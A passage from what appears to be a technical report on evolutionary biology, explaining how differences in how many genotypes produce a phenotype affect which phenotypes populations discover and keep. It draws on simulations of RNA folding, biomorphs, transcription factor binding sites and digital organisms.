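This is the earlier formula with N replaced by 3Lρ, the number of neighbours that keep the phenotype. For a strand of 20 letters with a robustness of one half, 3Lρ is 30. A uniform population of 10,000 therefore finds new phenotypes no faster than the earlier formula predicts for a population of 30.

If N is much smaller than 3Lρ, the population moves to a new genotype before it has produced most of the neighbours of its current one, so few mutants are repeats and the first formula applies again.

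| Population | Condition | Median discovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse | NLμ well above 1 | ln 2 / (N × Lμφ) |
| Uniform, and large compared with the sequence length | NLμ well below 1, N well above 3Lρ | ln 2 / (3Lρ × Lμφ) |
| Uniform, and small compared with the sequence length | NLμ well below 1, N well below 3Lρ | ln 2 / (N × Lμφ) |

The discovery time is proportional to 1/φ in all three rows, so a phenotype that mutation is a million times less likely to produce takes a million times as long to appear.

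Schaper and Louis tested the formulas on their random map with 58 phenotypes, using 1,000 individuals and up to 70 billion generations. The formulas matched the simulated times for very diverse and very uniform populations. For an intermediate population (NLμ = 1.2), they had to multiply N by a fitted factor of 0.099, so 1,000 individuals explored about as well as the first formula predicts for 99. The most frequent phenotypes appeared sooner than the second formula predicts. If φ is above 1/(3L), p is probably one mutation away from almost any sequence, and the population can find it without first drifting to new sequences.

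### Two billion generations of RNA

In the 20-letter RNA map, Schaper and Louis started a population on the third most frequent structure. Its sequences fall into several separate networks, which Srivastava and colleagues call neutral components. A population can move through each component one neutral mutation at a time. The largest component contains about 460 million sequences. The population had 100 individuals and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵ per site, which gives an NLμ of 0.02, so it was almost always genetically uniform.

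Mutations from this component lead to about 8,640 of the 11,219 structures. After two billion generations, the population had found 4,933 of them and had never produced the other 3,705, or about 43%. The most frequent structures took about 1,000 generations to appear. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding every reachable structure would take more than 10 trillion generations, so discovery times span about ten orders of magnitude. The simulation covered only the first six, and the rest is extrapolation from the 1/φ rule.

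The population explored even more slowly than the formula for uniform populations predicts, because similar RNA sequences tend to have similar neighbours, so a neutral step brings fewer new structures within reach than it would in a random map. To fit the data, Schaper and Louis had to multiply N by 0.070, as if there were only seven individuals. With this correction, the discovery time is about 500/φ generations, so a structure with a φ of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ had an even chance of appearing during the run.

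Structures with almost the same φ could still differ about tenfold in how long they took to appear. That is a large error for predicting the time for a particular structure, but it hardly affects the ranking when the times range from a thousand generations to trillions.

### A frequent phenotype against a fitter one

Those runs measured only when phenotypes appear. To see which phenotype fixes, Schaper and Louis simulated 12-letter RNA with two phenotypes, p1 and p2, that were both fitter than the starting one. The starting phenotype had 1,932 sequences. Its φ was 0.067 for p1 and 0.0015 for p2, so mutation produced p1 about 45 times as often. Neither could mutate directly into the other, so a population that reached p1 was on a local peak. The population had 1,000 individuals. Schaper and Louis gave p1 a fitness advantage of 0.002 and made p2 fitter by varying amounts.

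The product rule from the bacterial experiments (the ratio of mutation rates times the ratio of fixation probabilities) gives the following predictions for these numbers.

| Advantage of p2 relative to that of p1 | Predicted odds, p1 to p2 | Predicted share of populations in which p2 fixes first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45 to 1 | 2% |
| 10 times | 4.6 to 1 | 18% |
| 50 times | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 times | 0.55 to 1 | 64% |

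Under the rule, p2 would need an advantage roughly fifty times greater to win half the time. In the simulations, p1 was also much more likely to fix, even when p2 was much fitter. At higher mutation rates, p2 appeared at least once in more of the runs, but p1 had usually appeared earlier and many more times. At the highest rates, p2 was also at a disadvantage because it was less robust and lost more of its offspring to harmful mutations.

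This outcome is called the arrival of the frequent. Schaper and Louis contrast it with an older theory, free fitness, which adds a term to a phenotype's fitness that reflects how many genotypes produce it. Free fitness describes a population that has had time to reach a balance between mutation and selection. The arrival of the frequent happens before the population reaches that balance, because the fitter phenotype has appeared rarely or never.

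However, the test used a fairly modest bias, and p1's advantage was only twice 1/N, so drift considerably affected whether it fixed. Schaper and Louis also noted that the product rule can understate how likely a phenotype is to fix, because it assumes that mutants arrive at a steady average rate, and in these simulations they did not.

### Bursts of identical mutants

An average starting sequence in the 12-letter test had 2.4 neighbours with phenotype p1 but only 0.054 with phenotype p2, so at most about 100 of the 1,932 sequences could produce p2 in one mutation. Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation*, call such sequences portal genotypes. A uniform population almost never produces a phenotype while it is away from every portal to that phenotype. Once the population drifts onto a portal, the same mutant appears repeatedly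 until the population moves on. This series of repeats is a burst, and the average number of repeats is the M from the discovery-time calculation, N/(3Lρ).

Bursts change how much fitness matters. While the population is on a portal, successful mutants arise at a rate proportional to P_fix, and the population may drift away at any time. The chance that a mutant fixes before that happens is

P_burst = M × P_fix / (1 + M × P_fix)

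In one set of their simulations, with 1,000 individuals and 12-letter RNA, M was about 78. The formula then gives these values.

| Advantage s | Chance that one mutant fixes | Chance that a burst leads to fixation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 93% |

A hundredfold larger advantage makes a single mutant almost 80 times as likely to fix, but it makes a burst only about six times as likely to succeed. Once the advantage s exceeds roughly 1/M, a typical burst contains more mutants than fixation requires, so extra fitness adds little to the chance of fixation. The time to fixation then depends mostly on how long the population takes to find a portal. For a gene of 1,000 letters in a population of 100,000, Martin and colleagues put this threshold at only about 1%.

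They checked that bursts occur by letting a population evolve for ten million generations while every phenotype except the starting one was lethal. They counted how often one new phenotype appeared in each stretch of 3,000 generations. If mutants had arrived at a steady average rate, about two thirds of the counts would have been within one standard deviation of the mean. On the RNA map, only 0.18% were, while 73% fell below that range and 27% above it.

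The bursts also appeared when the simulation was repeated on a simplified map with randomly assigned phenotypes. Each sequence has only 36 neighbours, so by chance some sequences have several neighbours with a given phenotype and others have none. Bursts were stronger on the real RNA map, where portals to the same phenotype cluster together, so a population that leaves one portal often lands on another.

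In a third experiment, only one phenotype was fitter than the starting one, and Martin and colleagues raised its fitness advantage about a hundredfold. The phenotype then fixed about 62 times faster when mutants arrived at a steady rate, but only about 2.6 times faster on the RNA map.

They also repeated the test with two competing phenotypes, with a φ of 0.0074 for the frequent one and 0.00023 for the rare one. The product rule predicted the results well when mutants arrived at a steady rate. On the RNA map, making the rare phenotype fitter still improved its chances, but far less than the rule predicts. The population usually ended up with whichever phenotype's portal it found first, as long as both phenotypes' fitness advantages were large enough for a burst to succeed.

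The bacteria in the antibiotic experiments were probably not in this situation. Bursts occur only in a population that is larger than the number of sites but still mostly uniform, with NLμ below about 1. Martin and colleagues think that most microbes, especially RNA viruses, have too many mutants to meet this condition, but they expect vertebrate genes of up to about 1,000 letters to meet it. Nobody has observed the bursts directly, which would require the sequence and phenotype of every individual, including new mutants.

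### Why a large population is not enough

A larger population produces more mutants, so when the bias is modest, a rare but fitter phenotype should eventually win if the population is big enough. In the bacterial example, where the common mutation was 1,000 times as frequent as the rare one, the fitter type usually won in a population of a billion.

However, population size doesn't affect the discovery time as long as the population stays uniform, because the time then depends on 3Lρ and not on N. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* has a mutation rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per site, so for a 20-letter stretch of its genome, a population of ten million has an NLμ of only about 0.02. In this model, that population would take as long to find a rare structure in that stretch as a population of 100,000 would. N begins to matter only when it approaches 500 million.

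In a diverse population, doubling N halves every discovery time, but the environment may not stay the same for long enough. If it changes every T_E generations, a phenotype has less than an even chance of appearing before the next change when

φ < ln 2 / (N × L × μ × T_E)

For a billion individuals with 100 sites, a mutation rate of 10⁻⁹ and an environment that changes every million generations, the limit is a φ of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. A population of a trillion lowers it to about 7 × 10⁻¹². Many phenotypes could still be below this lower limit, since discovery times span ten orders of magnitude even for strands of 20 letters, and Schaper and Louis expect a wider range for longer strands.

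A phenotype usually has to appear more than once to become fixed. A mutant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of fixation, so its phenotype has to appear about 50 times on average before it fixes. Larger populations produce more mutants, which lets selection act on rarer phenotypes, but there is always a frequency below which phenotypes are too rare for this to happen.

### Dawkins's biomorphs

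RNA folding is a single map with its own physics, so the same thing may not happen elsewhere. Another map comes from biomorphs, the branching line drawings that the biologist Richard Dawkins invented for his book *The Blind Watchmaker*. A short computer program generates each drawing from nine whole numbers. Eight set the lengths and directions of the lines, and the ninth sets how many times the drawing branches. To show how much selection can achieve, Dawkins chose his favourite drawing in each generation and gradually steered the shapes towards insects and trees.

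Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, limited the numbers to a small range and generated all 46 million possible genotypes. These produced about 9.8 million distinct drawings. Around 9 million came from only two genotypes each, while the number of genotypes per drawing varied by more than six orders of magnitude. Much of this bias arises because, when the ninth number is low, the program stops before using all the lines, so the numbers that describe the unused lines can vary without changing the drawing. Some bias remained when the researchers held the ninth number fixed.

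A population of 2,000 individuals first evolved for 100,000 generations without selection. Of the three structures tracked, the most frequent was present in about seven individuals per generation on average. One of intermediate frequency appeared about once every 28 generations, and a rare one appeared twice in the whole run.

The team then set up a competition like the one with RNA. Mutation from the starting drawing produced one fitter drawing with a φ of 0.0097 and a still fitter one with a φ of 0.00019, about 51 times smaller. With 500 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.0001 per site, the rarer drawing was unlikely to appear before the first fixation, so it seldom won. This held for every combination of fitness advantages the team tried.

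The product rule helps explain why raising the fitness of the rare drawing had so little effect. The frequent drawing always had an advantage of at least 0.02, and a single mutant with an advantage of 0.02 fixes about 4% of the time. Even if the rare drawing were so fit that it always fixed once it appeared, each appearance would be only about 25 times as likely to lead to fixation. Since the rare drawing is 51 times less likely to appear, the frequent one would still fix first about two times out of three.

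These results make it less likely that the arrival of the frequent is peculiar to RNA, but much the same group of researchers produced them, and Ard Louis is an author of all three simulation studies. The competition was also artificial. Every drawing except the starting one and the two fitter ones had a fitness of zero, so populations could not evolve through intermediate forms. Martin and colleagues also point out that most of the drawings in Dawkins's book are complex and probably come from about two genotypes each. If only such drawings matter, there is hardly any bias.

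### Phenotypes that one mutation cannot produce

A phenotype with a high overall frequency, F, can still be hard for a population to find, because φ also depends on where the population is. In the 20-letter RNA map, 2,580 structures had a φ of exactly zero from the starting component, and the simulated population found none of them, even though some were frequent overall. This is partly because turning a C-G pair into a G-C pair requires two letters to change at once, since a single change usually breaks the pair.

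The biomorphs are an extreme case. From one starting drawing, single mutations led to only 261 others, so φ was zero for about 99.997% of all drawings. A mutation changes one number by one step, so a single mutation cannot turn a line that points up into one that points down. Among the drawings that were reachable from this starting point, those with a high F also tended to have a high φ. But a drawing with only two genotypes has at most 36 possible mutations, which usually lead to ten or more different drawings, so no strong bias is possible there, however uneven the map is as a whole.

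Phenotype frequency is therefore a reasonable guide to what evolves only if the population starts from a phenotype with many genotypes and the alternatives are reachable. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on φ that can be calculated without knowing the map. The limit falls exponentially with the amount of extra information needed to describe the new phenotype once the old one is known, so a new phenotype can have a high φ only if it is simple or similar to the old one.

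They tested the limit on five models, including models of daily biological rhythms and ringed seal teeth. The limit was informative in most, with a model of protein folding as a possible exception, but it rarely passed all three of their tests of predictive accuracy. Because it is only an upper limit, a simple or similar phenotype can still have a low φ.

When φ is zero, a population cannot mutate directly from one phenotype to the other, but it may still get there through intermediate phenotypes. Dawkins once failed to record the genotype of an insect-like biomorph and then struggled to find it again by selection. The shortest path that Martin and colleagues illustrate from a single dot to a similar beetle shape takes 13 mutations. If a population can also drift through neutral mutations, it needs fewer changes of shape, and so has fewer steps at which fitness might drop. A rare phenotype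 can therefore evolve if the intermediate ones are reasonably frequent and each is an improvement. The simulations with two competing phenotypes exclude such paths by design.

### How much fitness populations miss

Populations may miss most phenotypes without losing much. Catalán, García-Martín and colleagues (2023) argue this in *Entropic contribution to phenotype fitness*, while accepting that rare phenotypes are practically invisible to evolution and that this very likely puts the highest fitness peak out of reach.

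The size of an RNA structure is the number of sequences that fold into it. The logarithms of these sizes follow a bell curve, so nearly all sequences belong to the largest structures. Catalán and colleagues call a structure visible if it is among the largest structures that together contain, say, 99% of all sequences. As the sequence length L increases, the total number of structures grows roughly as 1.85^L and the number of visible ones as 1.68^L. The visible share therefore shrinks exponentially, even though the number of visible structures becomes enormous.

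The next step is to assume that each phenotype's replicative ability, the number of copies it makes of itself per generation, is a random draw from another bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is then about σ√(2 ln n) above the average, which grows very slowly with n. The best of a trillion draws is about 7.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten billion, 100 times fewer, is still about 6.8 above. For RNA, the best of all structures is 1.11σ√L above the average by this formula, and the best visible one is 1.02σ√L above, a difference of less than 10%.

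The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that replicative ability follows a bell curve, which Catalán and colleagues chose for simplicity. They say the real distribution is mostly unknown. If it were exponential, with very high values more common, the best visible phenotype would be about 16% lower, measured from the bottom of the distribution. If a few phenotypes were vastly better than all others, as in distributions with still heavier tails, the loss would grow with L and could become huge. The calculation also assumes that fitness is unrelated to frequency, which would be wrong if a task required a complex shape, since complex shapes tend to be rare. Finally, it assumes that every visible phenotype is available, though many may have a φ of zero from where the population is.

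A 10% fitness difference is also large for selection, and a mutant with that advantage would usually take over once it had escaped early loss through drift. Missing the better phenotype is inconsequential only in the sense that the population can still adapt well without it, and only as long as no competitor finds it.

The structures found in natural RNA are consistent with a strong influence of frequency. In their biomorph paper, Martin and colleagues cite a comparison that uses simplified descriptions of structures for RNA of 126 letters. About 10¹² such structures are possible, and the 68 that researchers have found in nature are all among the 96 most frequent. Selection must have favoured these molecules too, since a random sequence with the same structure would be unlikely to do the same job. But if frequency had no influence, it would be extremely unlikely for all 68 to be among the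 96 most frequent.

Catalán and colleagues suggest that the same pattern may arise because very few rare structures are much better than the frequent ones. They ask why selection would not gradually have fixed such structures if there were many. Schaper and Louis would answer that most of them have never appeared, which the discovery times make plausible. But selection can also build rare forms in small steps, as Dawkins's biomorphs were meant to illustrate, so long discovery times for a direct jump do not settle the question. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to make RNA molecules with rare structures and measure whether they work better than the natural ones.

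## DNA binding sites and digital organisms: small populations and high mutation rates

In the RNA simulations, a frequent phenotype usually won because the fitter one had appeared too rarely or not at all. Given enough time, however, a population finds both phenotypes and can move back and forth between them, but it may still spend most of its time with the less fit one. This can happen in a small population, where genetic drift undoes improvements made by selection. It can also happen at a high mutation rate, where a fit but fragile type loses too many of its offspring to mutation. In both cases, a phenotype's frequency has a much weaker effect than it has on first arrival, where the effect is directly proportional to frequency.

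### Gains and losses in a small population

Cells control many of their genes with transcription factors, proteins that attach to short stretches of DNA and raise or lower the activity of nearby genes. A transcription factor binds most strongly to a preferred sequence, and each mismatched letter usually weakens the binding. *Why Transcription Factor Binding Sites Are Ten Nucleotides Long* (Stewart, Hannenhalli and Plotkin, 2012) explains the typical length of 10 letters as a compromise, because longer sites are more specific and shorter ones are more robust to mutation.

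Suppose that a population is uniform and that each new mutant fixes or dies out before the next one arises. Sequence i is fitter than sequence j by s, and mutation turns either into the other at the same rate μ. A population with j moves to i at the rate N × μ × P_fix(s). It can also lose the improvement, because drift sometimes fixes a harmful mutation, so it moves from i back to j at the rate N × μ × P_fix(−s). Over a very long time, moves in the two directions must balance, and the Wright-Fisher formula for P_fix gives

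time with i / time with j = P_fix(s) / P_fix(−s) = e^(2(N − 1)s) ≈ e^(2Ns)

With a population size of N = 1,000 and a selection coefficient of s = 0.003, the improvement fixes with probability 0.0060 and its reversal with probability 0.000015. The population therefore spends about 400 times as long with i as with j.

For a whole phenotype, the time that a population spends with each of its sequences adds up. If phenotypes 1 and 2 have frequencies F1 and F2 and advantages s1 and s2 over the same reference type, the long-run odds are

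odds of 1 against 2 = (F1 / F2) × e^(2N(s1 − s2))

This holds even if the two phenotypes are several mutations apart, because the balance applies to every step along the way.

The theorist Yoh Iwasa published a result of this kind in 1988. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that it is precisely analogous to thermodynamics. A physical system settles into its few low-energy states when cold and spreads over its many high-energy states when hot. In the analogy, high fitness corresponds to low energy, the logarithm of the number of genotypes to entropy, and a small population to a high temperature. The logarithm of a phenotype's weight in the formula is ln F + 2Ns. This kind of sum is the "free fitness" of the older theory that Schaper and Louis contrasted with the arrival of the frequent.

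The factor is 2N in the haploid Wright-Fisher model, as *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* also gives it. In the haploid Moran model it is N, which *Detecting Selection on Protein Stability through Statistical Mechanical Models* (Bastolla, 2014) uses. For diploid populations, in which each individual carries two copies of every gene, *Dynamics of Transcription Factor Binding Site Evolution* uses 4N, with fitness counted per copy. The same N can therefore give thresholds that differ up to fourfold.

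The formula also requires a low mutation supply, which *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* states as NLμ far below 1, where N is the population size, L counts all the sites that contribute to the trait, and μ is the mutation rate per site. If μ is 10⁻⁸, a 10-letter binding site has an NLμ of 0.0001 in a population of 1,000 and 0.1 in a population of a million, so the larger population meets the condition only roughly.

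F is the right weight only if mutation has no preferred direction. Otherwise, the weight is the share of time a population would spend with each phenotype if all phenotypes were equally fit. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* uses this more general weight to study what happens after a cell acquires a second copy of a transcription factor. The copies may take on different functions, one may stop binding, or regulation may be lost. The probability of each outcome depends on both its fitness and the number of genotypes that produce it.

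### A binding site of ten letters

Of the 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible 10-letter sequences, only one matches the preferred sequence perfectly, while 405 have exactly two mismatches (45 pairs of positions times 3 × 3 choices of wrong letters). If all sequences were equally fit, a population would be 405 times as likely to have two mismatches as none.

Selection for the perfect sequence evens the odds when e^(2NΔs) = 405, where Δs is its advantage over a sequence with two mismatches. The natural logarithm of 405 is 6.0, so the perfect sequence is the more likely one only if

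2NΔs > 6.0

A population of 1,000 needs a Δs of 0.003, and a population of a million needs only 0.000003. The change around the threshold is abrupt. If Δs is fixed at 0.003 and only these two classes of sequence are possible, the population has the perfect sequence 5% of the time at N = 500, half the time at N = 1,000, 95% at N = 1,500 and more than 99% at N = 2,000.

We can extend this to all possible sequences by assuming that every mismatch lowers fitness by the same amount, s. Each position then evolves independently and holds the preferred letter with probability 1 / (1 + 3e^(−2Ns)).

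| 2N × cost of one mismatch | Average number of mismatches | Share of time with the perfect sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Each additional mismatch probably doesn't reduce fitness by the same amount. Genome-wide studies in *E. coli* and yeast suggest that fitness peaks near the strongest binding and falls faster and faster as binding weakens. *Simple Biophysical Model Predicts Faster Accumulation of Hybrid Incompatibilities in Small Populations* therefore uses a quadratic penalty, and treats an organism as inviable beyond a critical number of mismatches. Under this penalty, two mismatches reduce fitness four times as much as one. If the first mismatch reduces fitness by 1/(2N), a population spends about 56% of its time with one mismatch, 37% with two and only 5% with none. The perfect sequence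 is the fittest, but removing the last mismatch raises fitness too little to outweigh the difference in numbers, since 30 sequences have one mismatch and only one has none.

*Evolutionary meandering of intermolecular interactions along the drift barrier* (Lynch and Hagner, 2014) describes the same conflict for molecular interactions in general. Mutation tends to weaken binding, since most changes to a good match make it worse, while selection favours stronger binding. The "drift barrier" is the point at which further improvements become so small that they behave like neutral changes. It lies closer to the perfect match in larger populations.

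After a population splits in two, a transcription factor and its binding site may change together in each half. A hybrid may also then inherit the transcription factor from one half and the site from the other, and the two may not fit. The model with the quadratic penalty predicts that this mismatch arises sooner when the populations are small. Many more sequences bind poorly than well, so drift keeps a small population closer to the weakest binding that still works, and fewer further changes are enough to break the match in hybrids.

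A similar effect appears in a more complicated system. Khatri, McLeish and Sear (2009), in *Statistical mechanics of convergent evolution in spatial patterning*, simulated mutation, selection and drift in genes that respond to a morphogen, a chemical whose concentration changes across an embryo and tells cells where they are. Fitness was highest when the gene switched sharply from on to off along the gradient. According to Catalán and colleagues, finite populations had difficulty converging on the fittest phenotype because so many genotypes produced other phenotypes. This makes the binding-site result less likely to be an artefact of counting mismatches, although this is also a simulation with a fitness function that the researchers chose.

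### Why proteins are barely stable

Proteins may offer a natural example. Many work only when folded into a particular shape, and natural proteins are only marginally stable, even though engineers can fairly easily find mutations that make them more stable. Bastolla reports Taverna and Goldstein's proposal that marginal stability is simply the most common kind among sequences that work.

In the model that Bastolla reviews, fitness is the share of time that a protein spends correctly folded. If the folded state is lower in energy by g units of thermal energy, this share is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). Raising g from 1 to 2 increases the share from 73% to 88%, which selection would favor in almost any population. Raising g from 10 to 11 increases it by only 0.003 percentage points, an advantage of about 0.00003. If the population size N is smaller than about 35,000, this advantage is below 1/N, so the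 extra stability is nearly neutral. Since fewer sequences are very stable than slightly stable, drift then tends to reduce stability.

Larger populations should therefore have more stable proteins, but only up to the point where extra stability no longer matters even in a large population. Bastolla warns that stability alone is a poor stand-in for real selection, which acts on what a protein does. A protein that has to move to work might be better off without great stability, in which case frequency would not explain its limited stability.

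### How strong selection on binding sites is

Measurements suggest that selection on many binding sites is well above the threshold of 6.0. *The population genetics of cooperative gene regulation* cites empirical estimates that Ns is typically about 10 for the loss of a functional site, which makes 2Ns about 20. Even if only one of the 1,048,576 sequences worked, the formula would give odds of about 460 to 1 in favour of that sequence over all the others combined. Selection this strong easily preserves a site's function, although frequency can still influence which working sequence a population has.

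*Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites* estimated the strength of selection relative to drift for 12 transcription factors. For six of them, selection between a well-bound and an unbound site was clearly strong, with exponents between 18 and 335. For five others, the best fit implied that an unbound site is almost lethal and that the effective population is only a few individuals. Such a small population is implausible, so these five fits are probably poor guides to the strength of selection. Both sets of estimates may be too high for binding sites in general, since sites under weak selection are harder to recognize and more likely to have disappeared.

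The long-run odds are also a poor guide to a population that has not had time to reach them. According to *Adaptive evolution of transcription factor binding sites*, selection needs roughly Δr / (2sμN) generations to build a new site, where Δr is the number of letters that have to change. If two letters have to change, each change gives an advantage s of 0.003, μ is 10⁻⁸ and N is 1,000, this is about 33 million generations. *Dynamics of Transcription Factor Binding Site Evolution* finds that populations approach the long-run distribution so slowly that it is questionable to assume they have reached it, and that new isolated sites of more than about 10 letters are unlikely to evolve in the time one species typically takes to split into two.

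The formula therefore works best for sites that populations have had a long time to gain and lose. In a young site, the number of mismatches may depend more on the sequence it started from.

### Survival of the flattest

Everything so far assumes that new mutations are rare. When NLμ is well above 1, a type's success depends on both how many offspring it has and how many of them inherit its phenotype. This can give a slower replicator an advantage even in an infinitely large population, where there is no drift.

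Let U be the probability that a copy of a genome carries a mutation. For simplicity, we allow at most one mutation per copy. A type that makes r copies of itself per generation leaves r(1 − U) exact copies and rU mutated ones, and a share ρ of the mutated copies, equal to the robustness, keeps the phenotype. If the other mutants contribute nothing, the type multiplies each generation by

λ = r × (1 − U + Uρ)

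Suppose a fast type makes 1.1 copies for every copy a slow type makes, but the fast type has a robustness of 0.2 and the slow type 0.6. If 5% of copies carry a mutation, the fast type still grows faster, at a rate of 1.056 compared with 0.98. If 40% do, the slow type grows faster, at 0.84 compared with 0.748. The slow type grows faster whenever U, the fraction of copies that carry a mutation, is above about 0.21.

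Biologists call this survival of the flattest. On a map where height represents replication rate, the fast type sits on a "high and narrow peak", in the words of a Caltech news release, so a single mutation often causes a steep drop. The slow type sits on a lower, broader hill, where most mutations have little effect.

In quasispecies theory, selection at high mutation rates acts on a cloud of related genotypes as a unit. Wilke and Adami (2003) describe how the pressure to become more robust to mutations can then exceed the pressure to replicate faster, so a population can raise its average fitness even though its members replicate more slowly.

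Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested this with computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They evolved two populations from each of 40 different ancestors. Both populations in a pair had identical environments, but one had a mutation rate four times as high as the other.

In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The team had the two genotypes in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster genotype won when the rate was low, but in every pair the slower one won once the rate was high enough.

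Choosing the pairs with the largest differences in speed made the test harder for the slow genotypes, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated the effect. The two genotypes in each pair competed at every mutation rate, so the change in rate, not some other difference between them, reversed the outcome. The experiment did not measure the frequency of each phenotype, so it supports an advantage of robustness directly but an advantage of being common only indirectly.

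The mutation rates must also have been very high. If the fast genotype replicates at rate r and a fraction U of its copies carry a mutation, its exact copies alone multiply it by r(1 − U). Its slower competitor can multiply by at most its own r, even if all its mutants are as good as the original. A genotype that replicates 1.5 times as fast can therefore lose only if at least a third of its copies carry a mutation. In most organisms with DNA genomes, the fraction is far lower for any single gene.

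Viroids, small infectious RNA molecules that attack plants, are better candidates. Codoñer and colleagues used them to test survival of the flattest in 2006. According to Catalán and colleagues, Codoñer's team concluded that a type can maximize its fitness by reducing the impact of mutations, not only by replicating fast. The evidence for survival of the flattest is therefore not limited to computer programs.

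### How much faster a rare phenotype must replicate

Frequency enters through robustness, and Catalán and colleagues worked out by how much. They consider a common phenotype and a rare one that mutation can turn into each other at only a few points. Each then grows almost independently, and the rare one takes over if its λ is larger. For small U, the formula for λ turns this into a condition on the two rates of replication:

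r_rare / r_common > 1 + U × (ρ_common − ρ_rare)

Robustness here means the robustness of the sequences in the population. Over time, a population gathers in the parts of its network where sequences have many neutral neighbours, so its robustness is slightly above the average for the phenotype. The difference was about 7% in 16-letter RNA, and Catalán and colleagues ignore it in the final formula.

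To replace robustness with size, meaning the number of sequences in a connected network with the same phenotype, suppose that position j of a sequence tolerates v_j different letters without a change in structure. The size of the network is roughly the product of all the v_j. The number of neutral neighbours of one sequence is the sum of all the (v_j − 1), since each position can change to any of the other letters it tolerates. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the number of neutral neighbours grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the size:

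average number of neutral neighbours ≈ c × log(size)

A 16-letter RNA sequence has 3 × 16 = 48 neighbours, and its robustness is the number of neutral ones divided by 48. The condition for the rare phenotype becomes

r_rare / r_common > 1 + (c × U / 48) × log(size_common / size_rare)

For 16-letter RNA, the fitted value of c is 3.863. The formula does not specify the base of its "log", but it must be 10. With natural logarithms, sequences in a network of 250,000 would have an average of 48 neutral neighbours, the maximum possible, and the largest networks would exceed that maximum. The derivation also supports base 10. A position that tolerates all four letters multiplies the network's size by four and adds three neighbours, or about 5.0 neighbours per tenfold increase in size. A position that tolerates two letters adds about 3.3 per tenfold increase. The fitted 3.863 lies between these values,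 whereas with natural logarithms c could not exceed about 2.2.

Every tenfold difference in size therefore requires an extra advantage of 3.863 / 48 × U, or about 0.08 × U. A phenotype a thousand times rarer than its competitor must replicate 2.4% faster if one copy in ten carries a mutation, but only 0.024% faster if one copy in a thousand does.

Catalán and colleagues also fitted toyLIFE, a simplified model in which a 40-letter binary genome encodes proteins that regulate each other's genes. In this model, c is 1.7375 and a genome has 40 neighbours, so each tenfold difference requires an advantage of about 0.043 × U, roughly half of what RNA requires.

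The condition on λ was checked by calculating the long-run makeup of a population for all 206,821 pairs of networks in 14-letter RNA that a single mutation can connect. Most of the population ended up in the network with the larger λ, and the exceptions lay within about 1% of the point where the two were equal. When both phenotypes replicated equally fast, a network one-tenth the size of its competitor was nearly empty. In toyLIFE, the network had to be about one-thirtieth the size for this to happen. A small difference in λ is enough for one network to hold nearly the whole population because the difference compounds over the generations.

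A phenotype's robustness is a more reliable guide to whether it will win than the size of its network. The scatter around the fitted line for 16-letter RNA implies that a network of 10,000 sequences is more robust than one of 100,000 in roughly 6% of cases, so a rarer phenotype can win because it is more robust.

The calculation also leaves out drift, so it applies only to populations large enough for selection to act on the difference in λ. With U = 0.001 and a tenfold difference in network size, the larger network's advantage is about 0.00008, which is below 1/N in populations smaller than about 12,000.

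### Frequency through its logarithm

Both thresholds contain the logarithm of the ratio of phenotype frequencies, but for different reasons. Under drift, a phenotype's odds are proportional to the number of genotypes that produce it but grow exponentially with its fitness advantage, so the advantage needed to offset a difference in frequency grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. At high mutation rates, the number of genotypes matters because a phenotype's robustness to mutation grows with the logarithm of that number.

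The table shows the advantage the rarer phenotype needs to be as successful as the common one in the long run. The drift columns use the haploid Wright-Fisher model, and the last column uses the constants for 16-letter RNA with U = 0.1.

| Common phenotype is more frequent by a factor of | Drift, N = 1,000 | Drift, N = 1,000,000 | High mutation rate, U = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.0000012 | 0.008 |
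| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0000035 | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0069 | 0.0000069 | 0.048 |

From the first row to the last, the phenotype becomes 100,000 times rarer, but the advantage it needs grows only sixfold. Once a large population has found both phenotypes, modest selection is therefore usually enough to overcome a very large difference in frequency.

A larger population helps only against drift. The last column does not depend on N, because mutation removes the same share of offspring in a population of any size. But the advantage a rare phenotype needs in that column cannot be much larger than U, since the robustness of two phenotypes cannot differ by more than 1. A 1,000-letter gene in *P. aeruginosa* has a U of about one in ten million, so survival of the flattest hardly matters for it.

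In the toy map from the beginning of the report, phenotype A arose 900 times as often as B and usually fixed first. But in the long run, drift would favour A over B only if 2NΔs were less than 6.8, the natural logarithm of 900. With N = 1,000 and a fitness difference of 0.09, 2NΔs is 180, so a population that has had time to find B will almost always have it.

The same reasoning applies to why natural RNA molecules have such frequent structures. Catalán and colleagues note that most structures of 126-letter RNA come from between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ sequences each, while those found in nature come from at least 10³⁶. If a population of a million has found both a structure with 10²⁰ sequences and one with 10³⁶, the rarer structure needs a fitness advantage of only 0.00002 to offset the other's 10¹⁶-fold advantage in number. Even in a population of 10,000, it would need only about 0.002. Drift is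 therefore unlikely to be the main reason rare structures are missing from nature.

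## Random guessing against training: the role of overparameterization

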